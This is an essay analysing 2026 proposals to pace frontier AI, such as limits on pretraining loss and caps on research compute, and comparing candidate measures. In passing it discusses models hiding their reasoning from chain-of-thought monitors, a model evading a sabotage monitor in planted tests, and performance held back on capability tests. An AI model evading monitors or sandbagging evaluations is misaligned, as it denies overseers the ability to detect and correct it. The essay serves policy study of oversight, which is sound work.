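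In the same essay, Pachocki gives three reasons why this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing out any reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss are consistently better at working without written reasoning.

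Falling loss weakens the tool that developers rely on most to notice misbehaviour, which is a better argument for limiting how far loss falls than the general link between loss and intelligence. It makes sense to stop lowering loss until developers have another tool. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that can read a model's internal workings.

The milestone still needs a numerical threshold, such as a maximum share of planted sabotage attempts that may get past the monitor when it can't see the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got past Anthropic's monitor in 17% to 26% of such attempts in 2025. A numerical milestone would still depend on models not recognising the test.

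In his September essay, Pachocki also expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if development continues on its current path, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He sees defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. A shared limit would also hold back the models needed for this defence.

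### Four difficulties with the measure

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, analyse a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The paper lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges.

One difficulty is that average loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and company B splits it into 1,600 with an average loss of 0.65. B's average is lower, but its total loss on the passage is 1,040 and A's is 988, so A predicts the passage better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight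 models improve 52%* makes a correction of this kind for 19 models from different developers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. The set would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

Another objection is that you can't tell from a loss figure what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So nobody can say whether the dangerous abilities start at 0.70, at 0.72, or only at a much lower loss. Larsen and colleagues answer that this matters mainly for deciding when to apply a limit. They would apply one now because they consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate.

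The lowest loss a model could reach is also unknown, though it must be above zero because text is never fully predictable. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that better training could still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. Equal steps in loss may therefore be very unequal steps in what a model has learned, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to set a series of limits.

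The remaining difficulty, progress outside pretraining, is the most serious, and Anthropic made it the centre of its reply.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's own loss curve. He agrees with Pachocki that the aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

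The first is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. Epoch AI's public scores for those models differ from Anthropic's by less than two points.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
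| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Measurement error can't explain this difference, because Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4.5 ends at 139.4 and its range for o3 starts at 145.3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

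However, the comparison somewhat understates how well loss predicts capability, because o3 was trained as a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training, and scored ten points higher. Loss seems to predict capability fairly well among models with similar later training, but badly when that training differs. Pachocki could also reply that reinforcement learning can achieve more when it starts from a better pretrained model, so a limit on loss restricts what the later stages can eventually achieve.

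The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss gives companies a reason to focus on reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous.

Pachocki argues for that last worry in his September essay. He writes that a model may come out of pretraining with broadly good habits of thought, but that enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to distort those thoughts to reach the goal. More pretraining helps a model reason out of sight, while more reinforcement learning can distort what it is trying to do. Limiting only one of them may therefore reduce one danger and increase the other, and neither company has published a way to tell which is worse.

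Anthropic would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. The two proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange, since Pachocki's limits would already include "other measurements", but they differ over how much to rely on loss.

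### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov's study gives the only direct estimate. It covers reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one and fitted a formula that predicts the reasoning model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the reasoning model's release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held constant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%.

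If this carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving Anthropic's 29 points a year would leave about 15, the company's pace before October 2025. The limit would roughly cancel the recent acceleration without slowing progress further.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, which would push the share above 52%. But open-weight developers can learn from stronger closed models, and would have less to learn if those models stopped improving. The study weakens the criticism that OpenAI's data makes recent models look better than they are because the test uses computer code. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

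Larsen and colleagues worry more about what the remaining progress could lead to. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then most likely build smarter ones despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on loss alone would delay but not prevent the outcome that Pachocki and Kaplan both want to avoid.

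They also worry that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a company was cheating. It might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even though this could make the model's loss look worse.

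Their other main objection is that unused progress would build up under a limit, much as it does during a review. They call this an overhang. If the companies dropped the limit, or one broke it, any company no longer following it could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods.

A shared limit keeps jumps in capability small only if another limit follows it. Suppose a limit of 0.70 holds for a year while research continues at OpenAI's recent pace. If the companies then scrap it, the next model could go straight to about 0.54, a far larger jump than any the limit prevented. A limit with a fixed end date could therefore be worse than none. If the companies move to a new limit of 0.65 instead, the jump is 0.05, although a developer with a year of stored improvements might make it in a single training run.

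Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time beforehand. They think the worst cheating would be discovered and that companies could improve the standard over time. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods, because fewer improvements would then accumulate.

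### Limiting the computing power that goes into research

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift chips from capabilities research to other uses, mainly serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, capabilities research drops from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

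Cotra's formula, in which research labour and computing power matter equally, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cutting computing power for experiments to 30% of its former level would slow the improvement of methods to about 55% of its former pace. If the AI systems that do the research also run on those chips, their labour falls too, and the pace could drop to as little as 30%. Unlike a limit on loss, such a cut slows reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

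Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and don't think a year is enough, so they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. A company that abandoned the agreement could also move all its chips back.

A cap like this needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily get around. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for such a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still work when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts.

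Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would also restrict safety work and the public's access to models. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some kinds of work and accept that the boundary will be fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless projects as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research, and they ignore anything that takes little computing power. Ignoring such work makes auditing easier, but it assumes that big improvements need big experiments, which is still disputed.

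A cap on research computing slows progress but doesn't limit the size of any particular jump in capabilities. If a company moves at half speed and waits twice as long, it will make the same jump as before, but reviewers will have twice as long to prepare for it.

### Who wants to slow down, and how?

Some form of pacing has unusually broad support inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and others published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. Willison later counted 1,324 names, including Pachocki's.

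Employees of frontier US AI companies wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, a request that is easier to sign than a commitment to slow down. The autumn's proposals describe what those tools might be.

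In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. One of his reasons is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He expects progress to keep feeling fast even if companies do slow down. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic committed to only one of the plan's three steps, bringing in outside evaluators with employee-like access. The other two were requests to the rest of the industry.

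The November sequel turns the idea into principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists as required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Lotz reported that Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to research more capable ones.

Amodei's measures and Pachocki's limits restrict different things. The 14-day wait applies after every frontier model, however much it improves on the last, and begins only after the jump in capability has happened. A speed limit restricts progress per year, so a company can still make a bigger jump by waiting longer. Only a limit on the level of capability restricts the jump directly. It doesn't limit how fast companies reach that level, so the two kinds of limit would work better together than either alone.

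Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field can agree on common limits. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he connects the idea to the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards. But Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had reached the limit or whether the milestone had been met.

The companies' interests also differ. If they all stop at the same level, those behind can keep going until they catch up with the leader. The leader may prefer this to stopping alone, since nobody can overtake it while the agreement holds. But it has more to gain than the others if the agreement ends early.

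Developers outside the agreement could overtake those inside it. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, when the best public score was 162.5. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap represents less than five months of progress. American models released that autumn may have widened it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that a slowdown in one country can't last long enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, who rejects a pause, seems to think the right choices within the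 US could be enough. A shared limit among American companies fits his position better than Lifland's, but it would have to rise whenever outsiders came close to it.

### Four possible limits compared

A useful limit should prevent a model from being built in the first place, be hard to cheat, be checkable by outsiders, and track how dangerous models are. None of the leading candidates meets all four criteria.

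| Limit on | Measurable before training? | Can a developer game it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan for the run | Hard to fake, but better methods get around it | Partly, from chips and electricity use | Less each year |
| Pretraining loss | Partly: forecasts first, then readings during the run | Yes, through data, tokens or training method | Yes, with access to the pretrained model and a secret test set | Partly: misses reinforcement learning |
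| Capability index | No, only a forecast | Yes, by holding back a model's performance on tests | Yes for public models; internal ones need access | Best overall, but blurs particular dangers |
| Research speed-up | No, it appears afterwards | Yes, through the choice of baseline | Only with deep access to the company | Closely for self-improvement, hardly for misuse |

Training compute is the easiest measure to apply when deciding whether to build a model, since a company knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. But algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit, as it does the legal thresholds. In the worked example after the speed-up, a fixed limit would still allow effective compute to grow 27-fold within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that loss is a much better measure than computing power because more efficient training seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

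The table understates one advantage of loss. A developer can track it during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit, even if the forecast was wrong. A capability index can't be used this way because a half-trained model can't yet do most of the tests.

The index captures gains from every stage of training, but it is imprecise at the top, where a limit would apply. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. A company whose model scored 163 under a limit of 164 could not prove that it had complied, or even be sure of it. Two models with the same score may also differ greatly in how well they build exploits or help with biological weapons, so separate limits for those abilities would still make sense.

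A limit on the measured research speed-up would address the concern about self-improvement most directly, but it is the hardest to enforce. If companies had agreed to stop at a twofold speed-up, METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had to stop.

On present evidence, the most workable arrangement is a limit on loss during pretraining, followed by separate limits on capability and the ability to evade monitoring before the model is used internally. Audited figures for computing power would give outsiders a way to notice a large secret training run. A company could still cheat on any one of these checks, but it would be harder to hide a big advance from all of them. Reviewers would also need to carry out the later tests, so the arrangement would combine limits with review.

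Whichever measures developers choose may need replacing quickly. At the start of 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI assumed models would improve through bigger pretraining runs, just as pretraining seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to reasoning. A limit written then that covered only reasoning would have missed the sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026, and a limit on loss written today could miss the next source of improvement. An agreement therefore needs a way to change its measures that a company close to a limit can't use to escape that limit.
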